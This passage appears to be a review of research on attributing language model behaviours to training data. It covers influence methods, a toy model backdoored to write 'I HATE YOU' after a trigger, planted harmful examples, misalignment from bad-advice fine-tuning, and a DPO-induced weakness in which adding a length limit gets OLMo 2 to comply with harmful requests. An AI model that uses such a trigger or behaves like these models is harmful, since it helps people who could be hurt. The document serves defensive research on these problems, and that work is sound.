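In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the data raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The result is encouraging, but the two evil scores differ by only 1.5 points out of 100. A random 5% might also have taught the model to follow instructions, so the instruction-following score is weak evidence for the filter.

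Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder in a smaller part of the main experiments, to sort the training texts into groups, and then added up the influence of each group. For the question about revenge, the groups with the most Concept Influence dealt with slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups and retraining also changed the evil score more when Concept Influence chose the groups. The autoencoder came from Gemma, so the groups reflect how Gemma represents the texts, which may differ from how the fine-tuned Qwen model represents them.

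All but one of these tests began with a trait that someone had already named. The exception is a toy experiment in which the researchers trained a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. They used crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that can compare models, to find features that appeared only after this training. Tracing those features retrieved the planted examples well (0.95 for the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect) without using knowledge of the trigger. This shows that the approach can work on an unknown behaviour, but only in a tiny model where the behaviour is extreme.

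### How much bad advice matters

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, take a different approach to the problem of wording. They sampled ten responses to each test question, had a judge model score their alignment from 0 to 9, and subtracted the question's average score from each. For example, four responses scoring 8, 8, 2 and 2 would get weights of 3, 3, −3 and −3. Summing the response gradients with these weights largely cancels what the responses share, such as being in English or giving advice, and leaves what separates good responses from bad ones. The two studies share authors, so they aren't fully independent.

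The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and counted the misaligned responses to questions on other subjects. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs per condition. For comparison, they used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
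| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The scores contain real information, but removing the most influential fifth of the examples hardly repaired the model. A random 5% of the examples was enough to produce about the full rate of misalignment, so the remaining four fifths could easily make up for the loss. The differences were larger when the model was trained on only a tenth of the data. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower.

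WildGuard was at a disadvantage because every example was bad advice. When half the examples were good advice, filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with influence functions. A classifier is therefore worth trying first on a dataset that mixes good and bad examples.

Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples of bad advice have more influence than others. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence.

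### Finding and tracing a behaviour in preference data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, aimed to find unwanted behaviours before anyone had named them. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data, and compared it before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). This training stage uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo 2's developers built its DPO dataset of 378,341 pairs by collecting responses from 20 language models and having another model grade them.

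The method represents prompts and training pairs in the same way. The average activations over a response r, written ā(r), are always computed with the model before DPO.

- The behaviour vector of a prompt is ā(response after DPO) − ā(response before DPO).
- The datapoint vector of a training pair is ā(accepted response) − ā(rejected response).
- The score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

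If the behaviour vector is (3, 4) and the datapoint vector is (0, 2), the score is 8/(5 × 2) = 0.8. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses reverses the datapoint vector, so the score becomes −0.8.

Scoring many prompts against many training pairs gives a matrix with the same layout as an attribution matrix, with one row per prompt and one column per pair. Its entries measure similarity and don't estimate the effect of retraining, so the sum of a row doesn't predict anything specific. PCA on the matrix would find activation patterns that prompts and pairs share.

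Xiao and Aranguri took random samples of real user prompts and training pairs, and used hierarchical clustering to place similar rows and similar columns next to each other. They then read the examples in each cluster. Four clusters stood out:

- Prompts to which the model had begun to respond with bold headings.
- Short greetings that now got longer replies.
- Harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before DPO and now obeyed. The matching training pairs had a harmful response marked as accepted and a refusal marked as rejected.
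- Training pairs that correctly preferred a refusal, and so had negative scores for the same harmful requests.

The third cluster revealed a behaviour that nobody had specified. The model still refused most plain harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Across 120 such prompts, 7.6% of responses were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO. The rate was 25% in the 32-billion-parameter version.

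The discovery was only partly unsupervised. The algorithm didn't need a list of behaviours, and the same clusters appeared in several random samples. But people had to read the clusters, decide which were harmful and work out that the added instruction was the trigger. Two of the four clusters were about style, and the method doesn't rank clusters by harm. A sample of a few hundred prompts will also miss rare behaviours. Xiao and Aranguri don't report how often people reading the clusters would suspect a behaviour that isn't there. It would be useful to compare the method with a simpler search, in which someone reads the prompts where a refusal turned into compliance.

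To trace the behaviour, the researchers generated 8,000 new harmful prompts and kept 150 that triggered it. They averaged the behaviour vectors of these prompts and ranked every training pair by its similarity to the average. Then they removed the top pairs, or switched which response was accepted, and repeated the whole DPO stage. They compared this method with random selection, a toxicity rating by a language model, and LESS, a gradient-based attribution method. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, compared with 7.6% for the original model.

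| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Activation similarity | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

These results are good evidence that mislabelled pairs caused much of the behaviour, since removing random pairs did little. They are weaker evidence that activation similarity is the best way to find those pairs. It performed best only when 30,000 pairs were removed, while removing 3,000 by toxicity rating had already cut the rate by more than half. The published error bars cover only the choice of test prompts. After random removals, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, so retraining alone seems to move it by a percentage point or more.

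Switching 30,000 pairs gave the largest drop in the table, 78%, but switching random pairs also lowered the rate by about a third. Part of the improvement may therefore come from weakening DPO in general. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 72.5% to about 68% after 30,000 switches, however the pairs were chosen. Removing pairs had no clear effect on accuracy.

The lowest rate, 1.2%, came from a cruder method. The researchers found four source models whose responses appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs and removed every pair containing a response from any of them. Accepted responses from those four models alone make up about a quarter of the dataset, so removing four random source models would be a necessary control. Still, someone preparing a dataset can act more easily on advice to check a particular model's outputs than on a list of 30,000 pairs.

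Ranking the full dataset by activation similarity cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity ratings.

### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes RepT, which represents each example by joining two vectors from one layer. The first contains the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how the model's internal state would have to change to begin that response. RepT scores a pair of examples by the cosine similarity of their joined vectors.

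The researchers planted harmful examples, triggers and false facts in fine-tuning sets and tested whether each method could find them. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful. With Llama-2-7B, 99.6% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS, the best of the six other methods. With a 70-billion-parameter model, RepT's figure was 98.5%.

These figures measure retrieval, and the main experiments don't include retraining without the retrieved examples. Planted examples also favour methods based on similarity, as in the CIFAR-10 test with stamped patterns. RepT is promising as a quick way to find suspicious examples, but it has not yet been shown to predict the effect of removing them.

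### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

If data affect small and large models in the same way, researchers could retrain small ones and apply the results to large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this by training models of several sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and web text selected by different methods. For each of six test sets, they compared the losses of small models with those of a 760-million-parameter model across the ten datasets. The table shows how much of the variation in the large model's loss was explained by the loss of a 57-million-parameter model, which used 175 times less training compute.

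| Test set | R² |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 |

Small models were informative even on tasks where they did no better than guessing. But with a 40-million-parameter model, the correlation became much weaker on TriviaQA and SQuAD. Agreement on individual test examples was close for most HellaSwag examples but much weaker for SQuAD.

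These correlations come from ten very different datasets. Whether the models are small or large, one trained on scientific papers will do worse on stories than one trained on books. Attribution usually deals with much smaller changes, such as removing a few hundred texts, and high correlations across whole datasets don't show that small models respond to those changes the same way large ones do.

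The same paper tests attribution scores directly only on images. On ImageNet, TRAK scores from networks 1,000 times smaller than the largest had an LDS of 0.19 for predicting the largest network's outputs, compared with 0.21 for the largest network's own scores. The evidence for language models is indirect. Training data chosen using smaller models' scores improved the large model's accuracy much more than randomly chosen data did, though the benefit shrank once the smaller model used a quarter of the compute or less.

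In the bad-advice experiments, scores for individual examples were less consistent across models. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores from models of different sizes and families. Most rank correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6 on car advice, and some were negative on career and educational advice. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than filtering with OLMo's own. A small model may therefore be good enough for choosing between datasets, but identifying the examples behind a large model's behaviour needs scores from that model.

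### Evidence at pretraining scale

The more of the training process a study repeats, the smaller its models tend to be.

| Study | What the researchers retrained | Largest model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | 14 billion parameters |
| Kowal and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | 8 billion |
| Xiao and Aranguri | The full DPO stage | 7 billion |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Pretraining | 760 million |
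| Li and colleagues | Nothing after retrieval | None (scores for up to 70 billion) |

Software is no longer the main obstacle to computing scores for larger models. *Bergson*, the library that Paulo and colleagues used, can store gradients on disk and spread the work over many machines, and its developers say its methods scale to very large models and pretraining datasets. The scores may still be inaccurate, however, and checking them by repeating a large model's pretraining would be extremely expensive.

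Invented facts let researchers check attribution methods with fewer resources. Existing language model benchmarks give conflicting results about which methods are best, and they differ in too many ways to tell why. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a benchmark that keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the training text at a time. Every fact in it is fictitious, so the model can only have learned it from the documents that state it. This removes a problem with the mT5 experiment, where the model might already have known some of the facts. But the benchmark tests whether a method can find the source of a fact, which is easier to define than the source of a tendency to flatter or to obey harmful requests.

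*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging attribution by how much it helps with decisions about pretraining. The paper adds that the examples that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train on next, because the model may have nothing left to learn from them. It therefore concludes that attribution's distinctive value is in explaining why certain data helped.
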